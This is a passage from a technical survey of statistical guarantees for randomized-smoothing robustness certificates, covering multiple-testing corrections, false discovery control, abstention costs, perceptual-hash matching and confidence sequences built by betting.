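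Replacing Holm with Bonferroni changed very little. On Cityscapes at a single scale, it added at most 0.31 percentage points of abstentions, and on Pascal Context the results changed by less than 0.01 points. Fischer and colleagues suggest that most pixels have probabilities far from τ. This fits the arithmetic above, since Holm's method typically lowers the required vote count by one, and few pixels have exactly the count where that matters. The exception was a network that averages its outputs over several scales, where Bonferroni added 1.7 points of abstentions and lowered a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions by 1.9 points. Holm's method takes about 0.1 seconds on an image that needs 70 seconds or more in total, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

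*Localized Randomized Smoothing* (2022) takes into account that an attacker must use one perturbation for the entire image, whereas SEGCERTIFY assumes that the attacker can aim the whole perturbation at any one pixel. In many models, each output depends mostly on the nearby part of the input, so an attacker has to divide the perturbation between distant regions and may be unable to change all the predictions at once. The method smooths each cell of a grid separately, takes a majority vote within the cell, and joins the cells into a complete map, which it certifies collectively. This can strengthen the certificate, but the sampled probabilities still have to hold for all the pixels together.

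### Allowing a few false pixels

A user might accept a few false labels among two million. Fischer and colleagues show that SEGCERTIFY can instead control the probability of k or more false labels. The simplest way is to raise the Bonferroni level from α/N to kα/N. The expected number of false labels is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most α. This bound again holds under any dependence. Fischer and colleagues use a stepwise version, similar to Holm's method, that certifies more pixels.

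If the user accepts up to 2,097 false labels in the street photograph, or one pixel in a thousand, the level rises to about one in a million, and a pixel needs 94 votes out of 100 instead of 98. In a simulation with a million components, allowing even a single error greatly increased the number that SEGCERTIFY could certify. The paper also mentions controlling the false discovery rate but treats that as outside certified robustness.

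Whether a budget of 2,097 wrong pixels is harmless depends on where they are. They would hardly matter if they were scattered along the edge of a road. But a distant pedestrian might occupy a patch of 30 by 70 pixels, or 2,100 in total, and errors from shared noise are likely to cluster. A deployer who cares about objects should set the budget well below the size of the smallest object that matters.

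Each of these guarantees covers only one image, so a service that segments ten million photographs may still produce up to 10,000 with a false label, on average. To have a 99% chance that every label in every photograph is true, the service would have to divide the allowed error probability of 0.01 among 2.1 × 10¹³ labels. A hundred copies would then be too few for τ = 0.75, because the bound from a unanimous vote drops to 0.703, but 123 would be enough. Pixels with a few dissenting votes would need many more.

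### Splitting alpha between the leader and the runner-up

A single label can also involve several statistical claims. CERTIFY bounds only the top-class probability and assumes the worst about the rest, namely that one rival class receives all the remaining votes. The full theorem from Cohen and colleagues also uses an upper bound U on the probability of every other class:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U))

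Suppose the base classifier labels 40% of the noisy copies "dog" and 20% "wolf", and spreads the rest over hundreds of other classes. CERTIFY abstains because "dog" has no majority. The full formula, with the exact probabilities, gives a radius of 0.29σ. To use the formula, a service has to estimate both L and U, and the two error probabilities must add up to at most alpha.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) argues that the intervals for all c classes have to hold simultaneously, so each should get α/c rather than the more obvious α/2. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and an α of 0.001, α/c is one in a million. The paper attributes what it considers the mistake of using α/2 to Voráček and to *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023). Voráček's main results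 are not affected in any case, since they use 1 − p_A for the runner-up and leave other choices to an appendix.

Delattre and colleagues' counterexample uses a multinomial distribution, which describes the counts from repeated rolls of a many-sided die. They say that without a proper correction, the probability that the intervals hold can fall below 1 − α, but they give the numbers only in linked code. Their appendix heading refers to α/2, but in the explanation they compare the full correction with using the whole of α for every interval, which is a different mistake.

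With ten equally likely classes, 73 noisy copies and an α of 0.001, a class that gets no votes has an upper bound of 0.0989 at level α/2, just below its true probability of 0.1. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten classes is 0.46%, more than four times α. The criticism is therefore correct that the ten intervals do not hold simultaneously with the promised probability.

But the certificate only needs U to be at least as large as the highest probability among the rivals. It doesn't need all ten intervals to hold. If U is the largest of the rivals' upper bounds, it comes from the rival with the most votes. In the example, U is too small only if none of the nine rivals gets a vote, which means all 73 copies choose the remaining class. The probability of that is 10⁻⁷³.

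This works in general. Suppose a separate batch has already picked the leading class, as in CERTIFY, and call the true runner-up B. B is a fixed class, though unknown, so its upper bound is too low with probability at most α/2. U is the largest upper bound, so it is at least as high as B's and is also too low with probability at most α/2, whatever the number of classes. Adding the α/2 for L gives a total error probability of at most α. The split that Delattre and colleagues reject is therefore valid when the service uses it this way.

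The guarantee fails if the service picks the runner-up from the first batch and then bounds only that class. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 40%, "wolf" 20% and "fox" 18%. With 100 copies in the first batch, "fox" will beat "wolf" more than a third of the time. When that happens, the service draws 100,000 more copies and calculates an upper bound of about 0.184 for "fox", which is correct for "fox" but too low for "wolf". The resulting radius is about 0.32σ, although the true probabilities support only 0.29σ. The chance of an unsupported radius is therefore more than one in three, rather than the stated one in a thousand, and drawing more copies in the second batch doesn't lower it.

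Delattre and colleagues' class-partitioning method avoids this error. It uses the first batch to sort the classes into buckets, one for the leader, one for the runner-up, and a shared one for the rest. As long as the shared bucket has more votes than the runner-up, the method keeps moving the shared bucket's largest class into its own bucket. Then it draws a fresh batch, calculates a lower bound for the leader and an upper bound for every other bucket, and uses the largest upper bound as U. It splits α equally among the buckets, of which there are usually three to five. The shared bucket's upper bound covers every class inside it, so the guarantee still holds if the method picks the wrong runner-up.

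In their experiments, with 10,000 copies per image, CERTIFY's simple bound did best when the votes were concentrated on one class, and the full correction over all classes did best when heavy noise spread them out. Class partitioning came close to the better of the two in both situations and beat both in between. By the argument above, though, the buckets are unnecessary, because using α/2 for the leader and α/2 for the rival with the most votes in the second batch always gives a radius at least as large. The gain is small. With 40% of 10,000 copies voting "dog" and 20% voting "wolf", the radius is about 0.25σ with either the α/2 split or four buckets, and 0.23σ with the full correction for 1,000 classes.

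*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) instead tests whether the first batch identifies the runner-up with confidence 1 − α. If it does, the method calculates Bonferroni-corrected bounds for the two leading classes from 100,000 fresh copies. Otherwise it uses CERTIFY's simple bound. The test guards against the "fox" error but has its own error probability, which a deployer has to add to that of the bounds, or else divide α between the two stages.

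### One upload and a million reference images

Image matching multiplies the statements in another way. Platforms recognise copies of known images with perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for images that look similar. The platform compares the code of each uploaded image with those of stored reference images, for example of banned material. An attacker tries to alter a known image so that it no longer matches. Sun and colleagues propose a defence called DualShield, which changes each reference image slightly before publication to make it easier to match. It also smooths the comparison by adding noise to both the reference and the upload, checking whether their ordinary hashes match, and taking the majority answer over many such noisy pairs. It bounds that answer's probability using 5,000 pairs, with alpha at 0.001.

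The abstract describes the result as "formally guaranteeing" that no perturbation of the upload within a radius of about 0.3 can evade matching. In the theorem, this holds with probability at least 1 − α over the certification samples, and an appendix specifies that this confidence is "pointwise for each certified pair". The evaluation covered 300 pairs for each of eight hashes, or 2,400 statements, of which up to 2.4 could be false on average at α = 0.001. If a platform certified one upload against a million references at the same α, up to 1,000 statements could be false on average.

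A real upload would produce far fewer false statements, because an unrelated reference matches almost none of the noisy pairs and only borderline pairs contribute. A platform that wants the guarantee to hold for all million pairs at once can use a Bonferroni correction, which also lets it reuse the same noisy copies of the upload for every reference. At a level of 10⁻⁹ per pair, the largest possible radius falls from 0.299 to 0.264. For ten million uploads against a million references each, with a 1% chance of any false statement, it falls to 0.246.

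Fixing a smaller radius in advance makes it even easier to correct for many statements. A radius of 0.2 at σ = 0.10 requires a match probability of 97.7%. If the true probability were no higher than that, the probability of 5,000 unanimous votes would be at most about 10⁻⁵⁰. With the hardened references, DualShield certified all 300 pairs at this radius for every hash. For pairs with unanimous votes, the statement remains valid after correcting for any reference set a platform could store.

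What "cannot evade" means depends more on how the platform uses the certificate. Each certificate applies to one pair of upload and reference, and covers versions of that upload. An attacker sends only the altered image, so a certificate calculated on arrival guarantees nothing about the original. A platform could instead certify each published reference against itself once, when it registers the image. It would then need only one statement per reference, however many uploads arrive, and each statement would cover every altered copy within the radius. But DualShield would still have to sample a decision for the altered copy, and it may abstain near the edge of the radius. If the platform treats an abstention as "no match", the attacker has evaded the system.

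The amount of computation creates another gap. Fresh noise for a million references would take about five billion hash computations per upload, so a platform would probably use the ordinary hash to select a few candidates first. The certificate doesn't cover that selection. Sun and colleagues found that attackers who knew the system evaded the ordinary hashes 98.6% of the time on average. If an attacker evades the selection, the smoothed comparison is never run against the matching reference.

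Those attacks used perturbations of length 40 to 180, more than a hundred times the certified radius of 0.299. For a 512 by 512 colour image, that radius allows a change of one level out of 255 in fewer than 1% of the colour values. A stable match can also be useless. One of the eight hashes matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, so against a million references it could produce a million true "match" certificates.

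## Abstention and the share of issued certificates that are false

In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet experiments, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, labelled 65% correctly and mislabelled 23%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%, labelled 69% correctly and mislabelled 30%. The extra sampling reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, adding about 4 points of correct labels and 7 of wrong ones. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were therefore on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

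Abstaining made the remaining answers slightly better. With 100 copies, 74% of the answers were right, compared with 70% with 10,000. Issued certificates, however, can be much less reliable than alpha suggests. In the near-tie between "dog" and "wolf", for example, CERTIFY nearly always abstains, but every certificate it does issue is false.

### How an alpha of 0.1% can leave 9% of certificates false

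Suppose a service receives a million queries and tries to certify each one at a fixed radius. Only 1% of the queries, or 10,000, are robust at that radius, and the service certifies all of them. Each of the other 990,000 has up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, so the service issues up to 990 false certificates on average. At that upper limit, it issues about 10,990 certificates, of which 9% are false. If alpha were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the average would be at most one false certificate, or about 0.01% of those issued.

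In general, if a fraction π of the queries is truly robust and the service certifies a fraction s of those, the false share can reach about

α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + πs)

With s = 1, this gives:

| Truly robust queries | False share, α = 10⁻³ | False share, α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |

Abstaining on robust queries raises the share of issued certificates that are false. If the service draws so few noisy copies that it certifies only half of the 10,000 robust queries, that share rises from 9% to 17%.

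Like the earlier counts, these are upper bounds that ordinary photographs are unlikely to reach. But robust queries can plausibly be rare, since this happens whenever the required radius is large or the network performs poorly under noise, as the networks trained without noise did in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

A service doesn't know π, but it can use the number of certificates it has issued to bound the share that are false. With ten million queries, the earlier ceiling of about 10,310 false certificates holds with 99.9% probability. Under that ceiling, at most about 0.2% of the certificates are false if the service issued five million, and at most about 10% if it issued 100,000. This bounds the actual share, not just its average, but the service can calculate it only after issuing the certificates.

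### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on ten queries

To control the share of false certificates in advance, the service needs a p-value for the hypothesis "the answer is not robust at radius r". It can compute one using the test that SEGCERTIFY applies to each pixel, with the threshold set to Φ(r/σ), the lowest top-class probability that guarantees a radius of r. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 84.13%, and 95 votes out of 100 for the top class give a p-value of 0.0008.

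The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Wang and Ramdas review in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), takes K such p-values and a target false discovery rate q. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/K. It then rejects the first k hypotheses, which here means certifying those k queries.

The following table shows it applied to ten queries, with 100 noisy copies each and a target of 1%. The last two columns are for the e-value method described below.

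| Rank | Votes | p-value | Highest p-value allowed | e-value | Lowest e-value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.00000003 | 0.001 | 188,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 99 | 0.0000006 | 0.002 | 52,600 | 500 |
| 3 | 98 | 0.000006 | 0.003 | 14,700 | 333 |
| 4 | 96 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 1,140 | 250 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 319 | 200 |
| 6 | 93 | 0.0067 | 0.006 | 25 | 167 |
| 7 | 93 | 0.0067 | 0.007 | 25 | 143 |
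| 8 | 91 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 2 | 125 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.009 | 0 | 111 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0 | 100 |

The seventh p-value is within its limit and no later one is, so the service certifies seven queries. These include the sixth, although its p-value is slightly above its own limit. A Bonferroni correction at 1% would apply the limit of 0.001 to all ten queries and certify five.

The same counting argument explains why the procedure works. If the service certifies every query with a p-value below some cutoff, the expected number of false certificates is at most K times the cutoff. Benjamini-Hochberg picks the largest cutoff at which this bound is no more than a fraction q of the certificates issued. In the example with a million queries and a target of 1%, the cutoff is about 0.0001, and the service expects at most about 100 false certificates among 10,100.

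When most queries are robust, the cutoff can also rise above the usual alpha. The two queries with 93 votes received certificates with a p-value of 0.0067, so the service can no longer promise a failure probability of 0.001 per query. It can keep both promises by changing every p-value above 0.001 to 1 before it runs the procedure. The altered p-values are still valid, and in this example five queries pass.

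The false discovery rate is also only an average over certificates. The certificate for the query with 100 votes is much less likely to be false than the certificates for those with 93, and customers with borderline inputs face most of the risk.

### Queries that depend on each other

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires p-values that are independent or that satisfy a specific form of positive dependence. Fresh noise makes them independent if the inputs are fixed in advance. An attacker who chooses each query after seeing earlier results breaks this independence, and a platform that reuses the same noisy upload for many reference images can break it too. Under arbitrary dependence, the false discovery rate for K queries can exceed the target by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K, which is 14.4 for a million queries. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure compensates by dividing the target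 by this factor.

Wang and Ramdas avoid the factor by using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. To compute one for a query, the service can choose in advance the vote share it expects from a stable input, say 95%. It then divides the likelihood of the observed votes under 95% by their likelihood under the threshold of 84.13%. Each vote for the guessed class multiplies the e-value by 1.13, and each vote against it by 0.32. The e-value version of the procedure, e-BH, certifies the k queries with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(qk).

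To prove this, suppose the service certifies R queries. Each then has an e-value of at least K/(qR). A false certificate adds 1/R to the false share, and 1/R is at most q/K times that query's e-value. The false share is therefore at most q/K times the sum of the e-values of all the queries that are not robust. There are at most K of these, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most q. Expected values add whether or not the queries are independent, so the bound holds even if the queries are dependent.

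With ten queries, e-BH and Benjamini-Yekutieli have no advantage over Bonferroni, which certifies the same five and also tolerates any dependence. They do better on long lists. Suppose 10,000 of a million queries are to pass, with a target of 1% and 100 copies of each query. Benjamini-Hochberg then requires 97 votes per query, and e-BH and Benjamini-Yekutieli require 98. Bonferroni does not certify a query even with all 100 votes.

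### Answering queries one at a time

Sorting works for a batch, but a live service has to answer each query before it sees the next. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, describe a rule called LOND that sets the level for query t from the results so far:

α_t = q γ_t (R + 1)

Here R is the number of certificates already issued, and the weights γ_t are fixed in advance and sum to at most 1. Every certificate raises the level for later queries. If the p-values are independent or positively dependent, the false discovery rate stays at or below q at every point in the stream.

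If the service expects a million queries and weights them equally, a target of 1% means a level of 10⁻⁸ for the first query and 5 × 10⁻⁵ after 5,000 certificates. A photograph that is refused a certificate early on might therefore get one later. If the total number of queries isn't known in advance, the weights have to shrink over time. With weights proportional to 1/t², the level at the millionth query is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ if the service has issued 10,000 certificates by then. For an input on which all the noisy copies agree, certifying the same radius at that level takes only 3.4 times as many copies as at a level of 0.001.

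Xu and Ramdas's rule, e-LOND, uses the same levels and issues a certificate when the e-value is at least 1/α_t. Its guarantee holds under any dependence. In their simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, it made more discoveries than the p-value rule that is also valid under any dependence. The guarantee also holds when an attacker chooses the queries, as long as the noise is fresh. The e-value of a query that is not robust then has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened before, which is sufficient for the proof.

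An attacker could still exploit the rising level by first submitting thousands of clearly stable images and then borderline ones. The share of false certificates over the whole stream would remain under control, but the attacker would hold most of them. After 500,000 certificates in the example with equal weights, the level would be 0.005, five times the usual alpha. Capping it at 0.001 prevents this and doesn't affect the guarantee, because the proof only requires that the levels be no higher than the formula allows.

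### Certificates with different radii

All of this assumes one required radius. CERTIFY instead reports the largest radius it can, so each certificate rests on a confidence bound. The corresponding quantity is the false coverage rate, the expected share of published intervals that miss the true value. In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a correction for independent estimates. For a target rate q, someone who publishes intervals for R out of K quantities computes each at an error level of qR/K instead of q. With a 1% target and 10,000 certificates from a million queries, alpha is 0.0001. Xu and Ramdas's online version allows any dependence and any rule for choosing which intervals to publish, but it requires intervals built from e-values.

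A correction is necessary only because CERTIFY uses the bound to decide whether to publish it. If the service instead used only the first 100 copies to decide which queries get a bound, computed each bound from fresh copies, and published it even when the resulting radius was zero, the expected share of wrong bounds would be at most alpha without a correction. This share includes the zero-radius statements, so it is a poor guide to the share of useful certificates that are wrong unless the first round has screened out most of the queries that would get a radius of zero.

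None of the certification systems discussed so far controls the share of false certificates across queries, and a literature search found no other that does. Delattre and colleagues cite Benjamini and Hochberg but correct only across the classes of a single query. The closest application is *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), which uses the false discovery rate to choose model settings, such as confidence thresholds, so that only a small expected fraction of the chosen settings is unreliable. Running Benjamini-Hochberg or e-LOND over a stream of robustness certificates is therefore still a proposal. The theorems apply, but nobody seems to have measured how many certificates a real service would lose.

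### What an abstention costs

A service that receives ten million queries, uses 100 copies for each, and abstains on 12% must handle 1.2 million of them another way. With 10,000 copies it would abstain on only 100,000, but Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per prediction with 10,000 copies, compared with 0.15 seconds with 100. For ten million queries, that is 4.8 years of processor time instead of 17 days. As a compromise, the service could use 100 copies first and draw 10,000 fresh ones only after an abstention, which would take about seven months of processor time. Each stage should get half of alpha, because the second attempt is another chance to return a wrong class.

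Those figures are for ordinary images. An attacker who forces abstentions by shifting images towards the edge of the certified radius also makes the two-stage system do a hundred times the work. Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to certify a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin over the others. They don't work it out, but their formula for the worst-case vote share is enough. If PREDICT needs a true share of at least v to answer reliably, it will do so for any shift up to

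σ (Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(v))

For the dog photograph, with L = 0.796, σ = 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.41, this gives:

| Copies per prediction | Share needed for a 99% chance of an answer | Largest shift that still gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 59% | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 0.38 |

A deployer who certifies with 100,000 copies and predicts with 100 can therefore promise that the smoothed classifier's answer won't change within a radius of 0.41. But the deployer can promise users an answer only within a radius of 0.05, which is the more important radius for most users.

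Many services would pass the query to another model when PREDICT abstains. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not that model's answer. If the fallback is the unsmoothed base classifier, an attacker can force an abstention and then fool the base classifier with the same altered image, so the whole system may be no more robust than an undefended network. Sending the query to a person avoids this, but then the attacker can flood the reviewers with queries. Refusing to answer is safe where a refusal does no harm. In a filter for banned images, a refusal has to count as a block.

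### Controlling errors among released answers

Some systems for language models directly target the error rate among the answers they release. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) describes a system that compares the probability a model gives its answer with the probability under a simpler baseline, and abstains when the difference, called the lift, is too small. The paper reports answering 77.0% of queries at a 2% error rate across eight datasets. Its main theorem bounds the average lift. Bounding the error rate also requires knowing that answers with a high lift are usually correct, so the 2% is better read as an experimental result than as a guarantee.

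*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives a more direct guarantee. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers released from its medical model to fail an automatic check, such as a dosage rule. The method, CSA, scores each answer's uncertainty by how often five sampled answers agree, and releases the answer if the score is below a threshold. For each of 15 possible thresholds, it keeps an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the failure rate below that threshold is within the limit. It uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence. With a limit of 20%, each correct answer in an unbroken run multiplies the evidence by about 1.06, while a failure would multiply it by 0.75. If the total error probability for the 15 thresholds is 0.025, a threshold needs about 106 correct answers in a row.

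The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number released. It assumes that a higher threshold never lets in safer answers on average. It also assumes either that thresholds stay safe once they become safe, or that the service restarts the evidence often enough to catch the change. After 1,000 answers, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points for one moment chosen in advance, and a bound that holds at every moment has to be wider. Because of this margin, the hospital could not guarantee its 5% from the start by setting the limit to 5%.

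In practice, CSA did better than the theorem requires. Khosravi and Huo tested it in 480 streams, using eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions and several limits, and the failure rate never exceeded the limit. On a set of medical exam questions, where the model failed 31.5% of the time and the limit was 20%, CSA released 39% of the answers, of which 11% failed. At the limits chosen for the main comparison, it released 53% of answers on average across the eight sets, while five simpler online methods exceeded the limit in every stream. CSA also stayed within the limit in 100 streams built from 10,300 answers by models that kept training between rounds, although many of these streams were reshuffled versions of the same answers.

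In the 16 shifting-data tests where the order of the questions was deliberately unfavourable, CSA never broke the limit, but it released no answers in nine of them. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that CSA respected the limit and kept releasing answers in every test. The average failure rate of 3.2% counts those nine tests as zero, and the average for the other seven is about 7%. Another method, NEX-Conf, released answers in all 16 tests but broke the limit in 12. Refusing to answer is safer than breaking the limit, but a hospital that gets no answers still has to send its questions somewhere, and the guarantee doesn't cover that fallback.

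CSA can't be used without changes to control false robustness certificates. It learns from the automatic check, which it runs on every answer, including those it withholds. A service that issues robustness certificates has no comparable way to check which of them are false.

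## Confidence sequences for a single query

CERTIFY fixes the number of noisy copies before it draws any, and its Clopper-Pearson bound on p_A is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If the bound comes out slightly too low after 1,000 copies, a service can't draw 1,000 more, compute it again, and keep the same guarantee. Repeating this until the bound is high enough creates many chances for it to be wrong.

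A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one computed after each noisy copy, that with a stated probability all contain the true value. It lets the service stop as soon as the votes are decisive, or continue after an abstention, while keeping the failure probability for that query at or below alpha. Most certification systems don't use confidence sequences. Lin and colleagues describe the typical implementation in 2026 as a small pilot batch followed by one large fixed batch.

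### How a second look breaks the guarantee

Suppose "dog" and "wolf" are exactly tied on a photograph, so each noisy copy is a fair coin toss, and alpha is 0.001. After 10 copies, the Clopper-Pearson bound for "dog" exceeds one half only if all 10 votes are "dog", which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 0.098%. After 14 copies, the bound exceeds one half only if at most one vote is "wolf", which has a probability of 15 in 16,384, or 0.092%. Each look on its own stays within the permitted 0.1%.

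A service that looks after both 10 and 14 copies has a total error probability above alpha, which is 0.1%. Of the 15 vote sequences that pass at 14 copies, 10 have their "wolf" vote among the first 10 copies, so they fail the first look but pass the second. Adding these to the 16 sequences that pass the first look gives a total error probability of 26 in 16,384, or 0.16%. If the service looks after every copy, the total reaches 0.19% by the eighteenth. For looks after every copy from the hundredth to the hundred-thousandth, a normal approximation gives about 3%, thirty times alpha.

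This growth has no limit. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if sampling never ends, the probability that all the standard fixed-sample intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, contain the true value can be zero. This is because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average's largest deviations from the true value after n samples are about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the standard error.

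That happens only when n is about 10⁵¹, where √(2 ln ln n) reaches 3.09, the margin in standard errors for an alpha of 0.001. The practical danger is the thirtyfold increase over 100,000 copies. The mistake is still common. Kueffner and colleagues, who estimate the chance that a system with unknown probabilities reaches a goal, list seven earlier methods. Six of them use the whole error budget again at every look, which invalidates their proofs.

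### Checking at powers of two

Voráček gives two ways to build a confidence sequence for p_A. The simpler one computes a Clopper-Pearson interval only when the number of copies is a power of two, and gives each check its own share of alpha:

α_k = α / (k(k + 1)) at t = 2^k copies, for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

The shares α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on add up to α. By the union bound, the probability that any of the intervals is wrong is at most α, however many checks the service makes. Between checks, the last interval still applies.

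The later checks are strict, but not expensively so. At 128 copies the share is α/56, and at 131,072 copies it is α/306. What determines the width of an interval is the logarithm of 1 over the error level, and with α at 0.001 this rises only from 6.9 for a single fixed-sample interval to 12.6 at 131,072 copies. Up to a constant factor, the width after t copies is

√((log(1/α) + log log t) / t)

The law of the iterated logarithm rules out a confidence sequence whose width shrinks at a faster rate than this.

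The service needs to spread its checks out. If it checks after every copy, the shares have to fall faster than 1/t for their sum to stay finite, and the log log t in the formula becomes log t. Doubling the sample size between checks avoids this. Between checks, the service then relies on an interval from as few as half the current copies, but that interval is only about 1.4 times as wide. If the service instead checks every 100 copies and halves the error level each time, the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of copies. This cancels the benefit of more data, and Kueffner and colleagues show that the width never shrinks to zero.

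Doubling wastes some samples, because an input whose votes are decisive after 70 copies has to wait for the check at 128. For the experiments, Voráček increased the sample size by a factor of 1.1 between checks and adjusted the shares to match.

### Betting against a value of p_A

The second construction treats each possible value of p_A as a claim to bet against. Take the claim that p_A is 0.5. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each noisy copy, divides all of it between "dog" and "not dog". Money on the correct outcome is paid at fair odds for the claim: 1/p times the stake for "dog" and 1/(1 − p) times for "not dog", where p is the claimed value. If the gambler puts a fraction q on "dog" and the claim is true, the expected wealth after the bet is

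p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 1

times the wealth before it. No strategy can make money on average against a true claim, so a gambler who gets rich has evidence that the claim is false.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Ville's inequality says that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, the expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.001, the service rejects a value of p_A once the wealth from betting against it reaches 1,000. The true value has at most a 0.1% chance of ever being rejected, and the values not yet rejected form the confidence sequence.

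Ville's inequality applies to more than martingales. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) states it for any e-process. An e-process is a non-negative process that starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 under the tested hypothesis, whatever the stopping rule. Its value when the service stops is therefore a valid e-value. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that error can then be controlled without fixing the sample size in advance or dividing alpha among looks.

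The inequality can also be close to exact. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a simulation of 8,000 streams of 500 trials each, in which the hypothesis was true and alpha was 0.05. For the worst of six betting fractions, the wealth reached 1/alpha in 4.71% of the streams. The paper also warns that some implementations wrongly recompute the verdict from the current wealth. A crossing counts permanently, even if the wealth falls afterwards.

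It remains to choose the stakes. The fastest long-run growth comes from staking a fraction equal to the true p_A on "dog", which is known as the Kelly criterion. Since p_A is unknown, Voráček uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate. After H votes for "dog" in t copies, the next stake is

q = (H + ½) / (t + 1)

The extra halves keep the stake away from 0 and 1. A gambler who used the plain vote share would bet everything on "dog" after one "dog" vote and lose it all at the first "wolf" vote.

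### Eight votes by hand

Suppose the first eight noisy copies of a photograph give seven votes for "dog" and one for "wolf". The table tracks two bets, one against p_A = 0.2 and one against p_A = 0.5.

| Copy | Stake on "dog" | Vote | Wealth against 0.2 | Wealth against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | dog | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | dog | 9.4 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.833 | wolf | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.625 | dog | 6.1 | 0.63 |
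| 5 | 0.700 | dog | 21 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.750 | dog | 80 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 0.786 | dog | 315 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 0.813 | dog | 1,279 | 3.35 |

At the third copy, the gambler has only 0.167 of the money on "not dog". Against the claim of 0.5, that bet pays double, so the wealth falls to a third of its previous value. After eight copies, the wealth against 0.2 is above 1,000, so the service can reject 0.2 but not yet 0.5.

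The stakes do not depend on the claim, so the same series of stakes tests every possible p_A. The wealth is lowest for the claim that equals the observed vote share and rises on both sides, so the surviving values always form an interval, whose ends can be found by bisection. Here the lower end is 0.207, compared with 0.289 for an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound from seven votes out of eight. It is looser because it has to remain valid no matter when one looks at the votes.

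If all the later votes are "dog", the wealth against 0.5 is 989 after 18 copies and passes 1,000 at the nineteenth, so the service can then certify "dog" with a small radius. A fixed sample with one dissenting vote would have needed 14 copies. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5 requires p_A to exceed 84.13%, and the service can establish this after 55 copies if every vote is "dog". A fixed sample needs 40, but only if the service knew beforehand that 40 would be enough.

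The number of copies depends mainly on how far p_A is from the threshold. If p₀ is the threshold, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by nearly

D = p_A ln(p_A/p₀) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − p₀))

per copy. To decide, it has to reach ln(1/α) plus about ½ ln(πt/2), the cost of learning the right stakes along the way. For an input with a p_A of 40%, D is 0.50, and about 17 copies are enough to refuse the certificate. For an input exactly at the threshold, D is zero and the sampling could go on for ever. A service therefore needs a maximum number of copies, after which it abstains. Such a limit can't cause a false certificate.

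In theory, betting is the worse of the two constructions, because its width shrinks like √((log(1/α) + log t)/t), while the powers-of-two schedule has log log t in place of log t. The difference hardly matters at realistic sample sizes. After 131,072 copies, learning the stakes adds about 6.1 to ln(1/α), while the powers-of-two schedule adds 5.7 and allows updates only at its scheduled checks.

### Two earlier ways to save samples

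Before these constructions, *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) proposed sampling in stages. The procedure, CERTIFYADP, first draws 100 noisy copies and tries to certify a fixed radius. If the votes are not decisive, it draws 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000. Each of the four stages gets a quarter of alpha. At every stage but the last, the procedure also computes an upper bound on p_A and stops without certifying if that bound is too low.

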